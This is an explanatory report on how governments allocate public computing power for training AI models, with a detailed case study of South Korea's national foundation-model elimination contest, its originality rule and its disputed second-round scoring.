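# Public computing power for frontier AI models: open competitions and direct funding

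## How governments give out computing power for AI training

Public computing power for AI means chips, or time on chips, that a government pays for so that other people can train AI models. Governments have run supercomputers for scientists since the late twentieth century. More recently, South Korea, the European Union, Germany, Japan, India and Canada have begun supplying computing power, or the money for it, to organisations that want to build large AI models domestically. More organisations apply than the supply can serve, so each government needs a way to choose among them. Some hold open competitions, others pick a company and fund it directly, and several do both.

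### The basic terms

People in the field call computing power "compute". *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body on AI and society), uses the word for chips, the software that runs them, and the buildings, cables and cooling around them (Davies and Vipra, 2025). The most important chip is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which engineers designed for video games. It also suits AI because it does many simple calculations at once.

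Public programmes usually ration compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so ten chips for a hundred hours and a hundred chips for ten hours both come to 1,000. The unit is handy for sharing out a machine and poor for comparing machines, since Nvidia's B200, a chip from 2024, does about seven times as much arithmetic in an hour as its A100 from 2020. For comparisons researchers count FLOP instead: single arithmetic operations, added up over the whole training run. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. The two get mixed up constantly.)

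A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which others can build applications, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time, so models soon lose that status. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Figures for training compute normally cover both stages.

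### Why compute is scarce

Frontier training has grown much faster than chips have improved. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit industry tracker Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, which offsets only part of that growth, and the cost of training rises 3.5-fold annually. If a ministry awarded enough computing power for a frontier training run, the same award would cover only a fifth of one a year later if the trend continued.

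*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, forecasts that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year. But its financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre suggests that the main constraint is the time needed to get permits, grid connections and equipment. In the United States, a year's delay costs such a site about $550 million of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The paper estimates that getting from approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians from public data, and individual sites differ a lot, but the ordering helps to explain why the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance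 AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had under half. This leaves compute that a government without its own data centre can rent, though it pays the market price and competes with every other customer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that subsidies are the right way to attract data centres, and would prefer governments to shorten the queues for permits and power. Their advice concerns where data centres are built, so a government that wants a domestic company to train a model still has to decide which company gets the chips.

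### The routes a government can take

Governments that provide public computing power make two separate choices: where the chips come from and who gets to use them. Davies and Vipra sort the ways of supplying it into four types.

Generalist direct provision means large public supercomputers for all kinds of science, like those of the US Department of Energy. AI-focused direct provision means public machines built around GPUs, such as Britain's AI Research Resource. Decentralised provision links many smaller sites, public or private, as China does with data centres that its cities own. Market-based provision means the state gives out vouchers or subsidies for commercial machines instead of buying its own, as the IndiaAI mission does. A government that buys its own machines may choose the wrong hardware, and some now regard Britain's ARCHER2, which has no GPUs, as such a mistake. Vouchers avoid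 that risk, but they may subsidise companies that were already ahead, and they leave the country as dependent on foreign chips as before.

None of this settles who gets the compute. A voucher can go to the winner of a contest or to a company that a minister has picked, and so can time on a state supercomputer. The main routes for choosing are these:

- An open call with several winners. Any organisation that meets the conditions may apply, and reviewers divide the compute among the better proposals. India and Japan have both issued calls of this kind. The state spreads its risk, and every winner gets a slice.
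- An elimination contest. Several teams receive support at the same time and judges drop the weakest after each round. South Korea began one in 2025. The judges can test working models instead of reading promises, but the state also pays for teams that it later discards.
- A single-winner challenge. Judges compare proposals and one applicant takes the whole award. The compute stays in one piece, at the price of a decision made before anyone has trained the model in question.
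- A direct award. The government funds an organisation of its choice without an open contest, as Canada did with Cohere, a Toronto AI company. This ought to be quick. It also leaves no rival bids against which anyone could check the choice.
- An equity investment. The state buys shares in a developer, which can then buy its own compute, and the public gets a claim on any profits. South Korea plans to start a programme of this type in 2027, worth about 4.7 trillion won.
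- A publicly run developer. A public institution trains the model itself. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology did so with Apertus, a language model that they released in 2025 after training it on the national supercomputer.

These routes can overlap. Equity is a form of payment as well as a way of choosing recipients, and a government can hold a contest and then buy shares in the winner. Governments can also attach conditions to any route. Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions were open publication and particular licences, which may include releasing a model's open weights, the trained parameters that others can then download and run. Few programmes asked for shares or a cut of the profits.

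Contests can also produce national champions, companies that a government deliberately favours as its country's main developer. Critics who use the phrase usually have direct awards in mind, but an elimination contest that runs down to one team produces a champion by design, and a single-winner challenge can do it in one step. The winner gains a trained model, a team with experience of training one and the state's endorsement, all of which will help it in the next competition. The contest does leave a record of who else applied and why they lost, provided that the government publishes it. Davies and Vipra want independent bodies to allocate compute, using public criteria and clear rules on conflicts of interest, and that seems as necessary for a contest with one winner as for a direct award.

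### What an award buys

Governments announce awards in chips or in hours, and neither number says much about the model that could come out. The conversion into FLOP is a single multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

An award of 1,000 B200 chips for six months (4,380 hours), about the scale on which South Korea has supported single teams, comes to roughly 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 1.58 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. The B200's peak speed is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only when half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros, which cannot be assumed in ordinary training. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At an assumed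 utilisation of 40%, the award provides about 1.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

The EU has awarded some start-ups two million hours each on A100-class chips. An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the same calculation gives about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Such an award is nearly half the size of the first in hours but provides about a sixteenth as much computation.

Both results could easily be off by a factor of two. Utilisation of 30% would cut the B200 figure to 1.1 × 10²⁵, while 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for part of their training, could nearly double it. The calculation also assumes that the team uses the whole award for one uninterrupted run, which would be unwise.

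Buying 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of computation would cost somewhat more than $20 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with chips of the B200's generation earns nearly $200 million a month, and their figures for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, imply that a site of that size holds about 50,000 chips. Some models released in 2024 were trained with a similar amount of computation. Epoch AI puts Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at just under 10²⁵ FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

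The largest training runs have grown since then. Our World in Data reported in December that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 66 times the computing power of the B200 award and about 1,000 times that of the A100 award. The 1,000 B200s would take 33 years to do that much computation.

A ratio like 66 is imprecise. When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's size and training data, from the hardware, or in the worst case from benchmark scores. The method notes in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* give 90% intervals from threefold either way for the best-documented models to 31-fold for the speculative ones. With the middle interval, tenfold either way, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 660.

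There is also good evidence that Astra makes the frontier look further off than it has to be. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes training after pretraining. By that measure the gap is at most sevenfold, rather than 66-fold. McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more, but a government could plausibly close a sevenfold gap with a bigger award.

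A public award provides chips, but the team has to find its own training methods. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers. Finding better methods also takes compute, which the figure for a final training run doesn't include. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that most of the 2024 spending went on experiments rather than the runs that produced the released models.

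### Private money and public schemes

The gap is therefore wider when measured by total capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that came between the A100 and the B200. Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. A thousand B200s equal about 2,300 H100s, so OpenAI had something like 380 times that much compute for research and training alone. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before.

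Private money pays for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google's and Meta's laboratories use their parent companies' hardware. American public schemes mostly serve researchers outside these companies. The Department of Energy's supercomputers support scientific research, and the National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers access to compute, data and models. The pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies, and the $110 million total is less than one day of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

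The US government can aim its computing programs at researchers because American companies build frontier models without public help. Most other countries lack developers with budgets that large. Davies and Vipra heard in their interviews that even a modest number of GPUs can be transformative for smaller companies. A public award of a thousand chips may determine whether a team can train a large model at all.

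## South Korea's elimination contest for a national model

South Korea has given awards of roughly that size to several teams at once, after telling them at the start that most would be eliminated. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest, officially called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in June 2025. Korean newspapers shorten the name to Dokpamo and describe the prize as the title of "national representative AI", a phrase they normally use for a national sports team. Five teams started and a sixth joined in early 2026. Three remain, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

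### The rules at the launch

The ministry took applications from 20 June to 21 July 2025, according to AI Matters' *South Korea's AI Ambitions Intensify as 15 Consortiums Compete*. Fifteen consortia applied. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* lists applicants including the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telephone operators SK Telecom and KT, small start-ups, and KAIST, a science university. Every consortium had to include university and graduate students.

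Reviewers chose ten teams from the written plans and then heard their presentations. On 4 August the ministry named five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. Bizhankook's *'200 Billion Won at Stake'* gives the marking scheme: 40 points for technical ability and experience, 30 for goals and strategy, and 30 for the expected benefit to others. It also notes that the two favourites each had a former colleague in government. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, came from LG's AI laboratory, and the chief AI adviser, Ha Jung-woo, came from Naver. LG won the first evaluation and Naver left the contest at that stage, so the connections are a poor guide to the results.

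The target was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months. A team that did not improve its model would fall further behind the target every half-year as better models came out. A model could also meet the target and still be well behind the best. If the leading model scores 90 out of 100 on a test, a model that scores 85.5 meets the target but makes 45% more mistakes.

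The ministry planned to cut one team every six months until two were left, then support those two through 2027. A late-2025 Korea Times article, *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project*, reported that the finalists were due by the first half of 2027.

### What each team received

Bizhankook puts the budget at 213.6 billion won. The Korea Times rounds it to 200 billion won, or $136 million, for chips, data and research staff. The support per team has grown as the number of teams has fallen:

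| Stage | Teams | Support for each team |
|---|---|---|
| First, August 2025 to January 2026 | 5 | 2.8 billion won for data; GPUs for three of the teams |
| Second, January to August 2026 | 4 | 768 B200 GPUs; 1.75 billion won for data |
| Third, August 2026 to February 2027 | 3 | About 1,000 GPUs, worth some 40 billion won in rent |
| Final year, 2027 | 2 | 1,000 GPUs |

The state also bought data for the teams to share. The first stage had a shared pool of 10 billion won plus broadcast video worth 20 billion won, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The second stage had another shared pool of 10 billion won.

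Two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, received no GPUs in 2025 because they had won the contract to lease them to the programme, so their rivals trained on chips they supplied. Some teams then reportedly could not get those chips to run at full specification, and the ministry moved the first evaluation from December to January. The ministry called such trouble normal for large clusters, which is believable because thousands of chips take time to set up, but the contest would be easier to trust if its suppliers weren't also competing.

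Under the earlier assumptions for converting chips into computation, 768 B200s supply about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. For the third stage, a ministry official quoted by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]* put six months' rent at about 40 billion won per team and 120 billion won for all three. That is close to $30 million per team, or a little under $7 per GPU-hour. The three-team total for this stage is more than half of the budget announced at the launch.

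### The first evaluation

The teams showed their models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, and the ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. According to DigitalToday, a Korean technology outlet with the most detailed account of the scoring, it had three parts totaling 100 points.

Benchmarks counted for 40 points. Ten came from tests of mathematics, knowledge and long texts by the National Information Society Agency, a public body, together with checks on reliability and safety. Another 20 came from 13 international benchmarks that every team took. For the last ten, the judges used five benchmarks to compare each team's model with a leading foreign model that the team had named as its target.

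Ten outside experts awarded 35 points after reading each team's technical report and training logs. The logs record the progress of a training run and can show whether a team trained the model itself. Another 49 professional users of AI, including heads of start-ups, awarded the remaining 25 points. They tried websites built on the models and judged how useful they were and how little they cost to run.

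LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. It scored 33.6 points on benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and the full 25 from the users. The published averages for experts (28.56) and users (20.76) imply a benchmark average of about 30.4. LG's largest advantage therefore came from the user scores, which accounted for roughly 4.2 of its 10.5 points above the average.

LG and Upstage both earned full marks in the comparison with a target model of their choice. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that some companies had reached 100% or more of their target's performance, but acknowledged a remaining gap to the top frontier models, according to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). This is possible because a team can beat a slightly weaker target and still miss the national goal. Ryu also said the ministry had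 looked into complaints that the individual tests favoured certain companies and found that they did not.

NC AI had the lowest combined score. DigitalToday's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that it also missed the threshold for the benchmark part. The ministry published LG's total but withheld the other companies' totals to avoid harming them, so it is unclear how far NC AI fell short.

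### Naver Cloud and the originality rule

Naver Cloud scored among the top four but was eliminated for failing a separate originality rule, which every team had to meet regardless of its score.

The call for applications had defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developer carries out everything from design to pretraining, as opposed to a foreign model that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further for a new purpose. For the evaluation the ministry broke this down into technical, policy and ethical requirements:

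- Technically, the team must design the model, gather the data and train from beginning to end. It may use open-source components, but it must initialise their weights and train them afresh.
- As a matter of policy, Korea must be able to develop and run the model at any time without outside control. Open-source parts are acceptable if their licences carry no such restrictions.
- Ethically, the team must obey licences and disclose what it has borrowed.

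A model's weights hold what it has learned. Initialising them replaces them with fresh starting values, so the model has to learn everything again. An encoder converts images, video or sound into numbers that the rest of the model can process.

Naver's entry, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, used video and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of open models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver had disclosed this in its technical report. It had also kept the encoders frozen, so its own training never changed their weights. Experts on the panel criticised this, and the ministry decided that the model did not qualify.

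Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was only a small part of the system. The ministry did not take this into account. Ryu said that Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand, although the guidelines contained examples and officials had held information sessions, and that the explanation came too late. Published accounts of the briefing differ on whether the evaluation had finished when the explanation arrived. It had, according to Inven Global's transcript, but it was still under way according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). If it was, the judges could presumably have read a short statement.

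Korean academics disagreed about the rule. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University told DigitalToday that the decision was predictable, because a model meant for critical national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that the ministry should look at rights instead, because Korea need not insist that every part of a model was trained from scratch if it can freely modify and operate the model.

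The second argument is stronger on security than on building skill. Ryu accepted that the encoders had no licensing problems, and Alibaba cannot take back weights that Naver has already downloaded. Naver could also have swapped in another encoder later. But the contest was funding Korean teams to learn how to train large models, and a team learns nothing about training a component that it keeps frozen. Ryu said the minimum requirement was that teams should not free-ride on someone else's training experience.

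The exclusion therefore fits the wording of the original call. It was still a severe penalty for one part of a system, and the ministry seems to have reconsidered its all-or-nothing test. At the same briefing, Ryu promised that future evaluations would score teams on a scale according to how much of the training they had done themselves. Upstage and SK Telecom had also faced criticism over how they credited earlier work. The experts treated that as an ethical shortcoming, which, unlike a failure to meet the technical requirement, did not decide whether a team passed.

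### The extra call for a fourth team

The ministry had planned to drop one team in January but dropped two, which Ryu said officials had not anticipated. They decided to hold another open call to return to four teams. Naver Cloud, NC AI, all the unsuccessful applicants from 2025 and any other capable company could apply, and a returning team would start with a clean record.

The three surviving teams began the second stage immediately. Ryu explained that the state was already paying to rent the GPUs and that they would have sat idle while the ministry looked for a fourth team. He promised the fourth team the same total time, GPUs and data as the others.

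The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that Naver accepted its exclusion without appealing and said it would not return. Within three days NC AI and Kakao had also ruled themselves out. Industry sources in The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) gave practical reasons for staying out: a late entrant would face rivals with months of work behind them, it would have to take staff and money from its own products, and companies that had already lost once had since made other plans. A small firm had more reason to enter, because government-backed access to high-performance GPUs is rare in Korea and a start-up could expect to use several hundred of them for six months even if it lost.

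The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up that had reached the last ten in 2025. DigitalToday reports that Motif narrowly beat another start-up, Trillion Labs, and that the reviewers liked Motif's record of designing core components in-house. Its consortium had 17 members, including Seoul National University and KAIST. The original teams had from January to June to develop their models, and Motif had from February to July, with a joint evaluation in August.

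The extra call looked less like a fresh start after members of parliament examined its judging panel. According to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, five of the eight judges had taken part in earlier rounds, and three of those had sat on the evaluation that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. Repeat judges already know the programme, and few people in Korea are qualified to assess such models. But any eliminated team that reapplied would have faced some of the people who had just judged it. The head of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the contest for the ministry, told parliament in October 2026 that he would look at the problem again.

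### Did the rules change midway?

유 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?*, accuses the ministry of repeatedly changing the format and criteria during the contest. The ministry did cut two teams instead of one, add a team that had not been in the second-stage plan, and rewrite parts of the scoring between the first and second evaluations. It is harder to judge how much of this was unfair.

The extra team can be defended, since the ministry had always intended to have four teams in the second stage. But without it, the other three would have had one fewer competitor and more computing resources. The ministry had planned to divide the spare resources among them if no suitable candidate applied. An equal split of Motif's 768 GPUs would have given each team 256 more, an increase of a third.

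The new scoring is also fairly easy to justify. For the second evaluation, the ministry raised the weight of usability in the experts' marks from 10 points to 15 and split the 25 user points between professionals and the public. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said that the teams had agreed to the usability weighting and that the ministry had published it in advance (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). I put only moderate weight on the teams' consent, though, because companies that depend on the ministry for their chips are in a weak position to refuse.

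The charge holds up for the originality rule. The basic requirement was in the original call, so the ministry did not invent it to remove Naver, but it was much less clear how the requirement applied to a single borrowed component. In January, a reporter asked whether a disqualifying threshold had existed from the start. In the answer Inven Global printed, Ryu discussed the purpose of the contest and the treatment of returning companies but did not say whether it had.

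He also promised to minimise uncertainty from the start of the second stage, but DigitalToday found that the ministry had still not issued the detailed criteria after all four teams had begun work. An official at a participating company complained that this made it hard to set a direction for development. The consortia were already combining technologies from different members without knowing whether each one would count as original. Design choices are expensive to reverse after pretraining begins, so a rule that can disqualify the finished model needs to be settled before then.

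The ministry's general reason for changing the rules is good. Bae pointed out in August 2026 that officials had designed the evaluation about a year and a half earlier, while the field was shifting every three to six months. Between the first two evaluations, developers had turned towards coding, harder reasoning and AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A contest that ignored this would reward teams for building outdated models. Still, the ministry could have revised the rules between stages and fixed them on the first day of each stage, which would have dealt with most of the complaints.

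### The models

The contest has produced a series of large open-weight models. SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, had 519 billion parameters, or weights. LG released the first K-EXAONE under its own licence. NC AI's consortium had proposed a model of about 200 billion parameters, but ETRI, a state research institute in the consortium, described the work as developing a model at the scale of 100 billion.

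By the end of July 2026 all four second-stage teams had published their models. 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, compared them:

| Team | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Longest input, in tokens | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 262,144 | Free |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 262,144 | Free |
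| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 Beta | 314 billion | 13 billion | 262,144 | With written permission |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 1 million | Free, with naming conditions |

The total and active parameter counts differ because of a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces the computation needed, which is how a team could train a model with 750 billion parameters on a public award. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a second-stage award could train a model with 37 billion active parameters on nearly 50 trillion tokens, if none of it went to experiments or failed runs.

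Size is a poor measure of a model's quality, but SK Telecom's average score on 14 benchmarks also rose by 32.2 percentage points from A.X K1 to A.X K2, according to 안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. In the same article, LG's co-director Lim Woo-hyung conceded that his team's gains might look modest this time, but argued that a much larger model was a necessary step towards competing with the frontier.

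The licences affect how much the public benefits from the models. Bae told parliament in 2025 that start-ups, smaller companies and universities should be able to use the results. LG's second model serves that purpose better than its first because the company replaced its own licence with Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows anyone to modify and sell the software. SK Telecom used Apache 2.0 from the beginning. Upstage asks others to include "Solar" in the name of any model they derive from its own. Motif, which trained on the same public award, allows free use only for personal, educational and non-commercial research purposes, so a Korean start-up that wants to build a product on Motif 3 Beta has to ask the company for permission.

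### The stigma of elimination

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, although it had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. By then three of the six teams had publicly lost. "The competition created a stigma for companies that were eliminated," Ryu said at a press conference in early October (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). He added that officials had known of the risk from the beginning but thought it unavoidable, because they wanted intense competition to make up for the shortage of resources.

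Elimination damages a company's reputation with customers and investors. An industry official quoted in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) said people had worried from the start that the public would take elimination as proof of weak technology. That conclusion would be wrong for Naver Cloud, which had qualified on points. The ministry withheld scores in January to protect the losers, but this probably made the mistake easier to make, because outsiders knew who had lost but very little about how close they had come.

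Stigma also affects who is willing to compete. Naver and Kakao are large, well-known companies, and a second defeat could have hurt them more than a few hundred GPUs would have helped. Motif had less to lose. If that reasoning is typical, an elimination contest will have trouble persuading its strongest eliminated companies to return, which is a problem for a ministry whose larger aim is the growth of the whole industry. But the evidence is thin, and the companies also had ordinary reasons to stay away, such as the late start and the demands on their staff.

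Naver has still won public work since its elimination. In September 2026 the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop a foundation model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Smaller companies may find it harder to recover. Ryu said at the August briefing that Motif would get no special support but could apply to other programmes like anyone else, as printed in Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026).

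Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University argued that the state should treat the eliminated teams' abilities as a national resource. An Gwang-seop of Sejong University proposed testing the ministry's claim to be building an industry by looking at what happens to a team in the six months after its elimination. 서 (2026) reported both views in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*.

### The third stage

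LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are now competing for the two final places. The last evaluation was in doubt for part of September because the ministry was reviewing the whole project. Bae then said publicly that the evaluation would go ahead.

The ministry expected to choose the two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, published on 11 October. Many earlier reports gave the end of 2026, the date Ryu announced in January, and Nam still gave it on 5 October. The teams have until the end of January to improve their models, and the ministry plans to finish the evaluation around the middle of February, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. That is later than the accelerated schedule but earlier than the 2025 plan, which allowed until the middle of 2027.

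The ministry had not settled the criteria by November. It was discussing with the teams whether to hide the names of companies and models from the user panel. In the second stage, panel members had known whose product they were marking, and some teams believe that famous names attract higher scores. Officials objected that users can often identify a model by asking it questions, which is true but seems a weak reason to show the names. An industry source told 김 that the discussion was moving towards a blind test. 이 (2026), in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"*, reports that NIPA was still working on improvements to the evaluation system on 26 November, about two months before the models are due.

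The aim has changed too. Lee reports that officials now accept that AI has advanced too fast for the original plan, particularly since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Bae now speaks of bringing the Korean models closer to the open-weight models in global use. This is a lower bar than the one he used to stress, 95% of the performance of the best models in the world. The finalists will still get 1,000 GPUs each for 2027, and Ryu has said that they may either adapt their models to particular industries or join the separate 4.7 trillion won frontier project.

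## The dispute over South Korea's second-round scores

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, the late entrant, even though it led on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the company objected. Nine days after announcing the result, the ministry published the scores, so outsiders can now check how much the result depended on the models and how much on the scoring rules. With a different but ordinary way of converting one test score into points, LG AI Research would have been eliminated instead.

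### What the hundred points covered

As in January, benchmarks counted for 40 points, outside experts for 35 and users for 25. This time, 25 of the benchmark points came from the index and 15 from a test by the National Information Society Agency.

The version of the index used in August combines nine tests listed by 서, including tasks from real occupations, banking work that requires software tools, coding, physics, long documents and a check on how often a model invents facts. The index is mainly in English and doesn't test knowledge of Korean law or administration, a gap the agency's test was meant to fill. The agency's test had seven areas, including Korean, safety and following instructions, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

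Five of the ten experts came from universities, three from industry and two from research institutes. They could give up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the expected benefit to others. Among the users, 49 heads of AI start-ups accounted for 15 points and a panel of ordinary citizens for 10.

On the day of the result, Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported that the four teams averaged 22.5 points on benchmarks, 28.8 from the experts and 17.6 from the users. The gaps between first and fourth place were 4.0, 2.4 and 5.0 points respectively. On 27 August, 장, 김 and 이 (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*, reported the totals and Motif's own breakdown, and 김 later gave all four user scores.

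| Team | Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | about 22.3 | about 29.2 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | about 22.6 | about 29.2 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the totals, the averages and the index scores, and could be off by a tenth or two. LG's benchmark figure is its total minus its other two scores.)

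Motif needed to beat LG, which came third. It scored 4.0 points higher than LG on the benchmarks, but 2.4 lower with the experts and 4.8 lower with the users, so it finished 3.2 points behind.

Vice Minister Ryu told reporters that no single part of the evaluation had been decisive, but the scores don't really support that claim. Without the 25 user points, Upstage would have had 51.8, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, and LG would have been the team to leave.

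### Turning an index score into points

The ministry multiplied each index score by 0.25. Han (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, converted Motif's score of 47 to 11.75 points. The exact score was 47.4, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. That converts to 11.85 points, which rounds to the 11.9 that the ministry published.

Motif complained that this rule had shrunk a 16-point lead over LG to about 4 points. Any conversion from a 100-point scale to a 25-point scale would do that, but the complaint has some merit because all four models scored between 31 and 47. The index therefore separated them by only about 4 of its 25 points, and a 5-point gap in the user scores could cancel that difference.

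Two other conversions are common. One gives the best model all 25 points and marks the others in proportion, so LG would get 31/47 of 25, or about 16.5. The other stretches the scores from lowest to highest:

points = 25 × (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Under this rule Motif gets 25, Upstage 9.4, SK Telecom 6.3 and LG nothing. A lead that was worth 4 points is now worth 25. If everything else stays as the judges marked it, the totals come out like this:

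| Rule for the index points | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Team eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.25 (the actual rule) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Best model gets 25, others in proportion | 80 | 80 | 78 | 79 | LG |
| Lowest gets 0, highest gets 25 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 79 | LG |

The last two rows are reconstructed from the published scores. In the middle row, Motif is only about a point ahead of LG.

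This case for Motif holds only if the conversion rule applies to the index alone. Motif came last in the agency's test, with the experts and with the users. If the ministry had stretched those scores from lowest to highest as well, Motif would have received nothing for any of them and finished with 25 points, while every other team would have had roughly 60 or more. Marking every part in proportion to its best score gives a much closer result, but Motif still comes last, by less than a point.

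The official weights are also a poor guide to how much each part of the evaluation affected the result. A part on which every team gets nearly the same mark has little effect on the ranking, whatever its official weight. The experts' scores were worth up to 35 points, but the teams finished within 2.4 points of each other. The agency's test was worth 15, and only 0.7 separated SK Telecom's 13.4 from Motif's 12.7. The users had fewer points to give than the experts but about twice the influence, because their scores differed more between models. The ministry could have spotted some of this beforehand by running a few existing models' public index scores through its formula.

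### The two user panels

About 1,400 people applied to join the citizens' panel. The ministry drew 200 of them at random, with quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part. Of the other 15, some had conflicts of interest and some never sent in their answers, according to 안. Officials looked for and removed block votes, such as a full mark for one company or the lowest possible mark for another.

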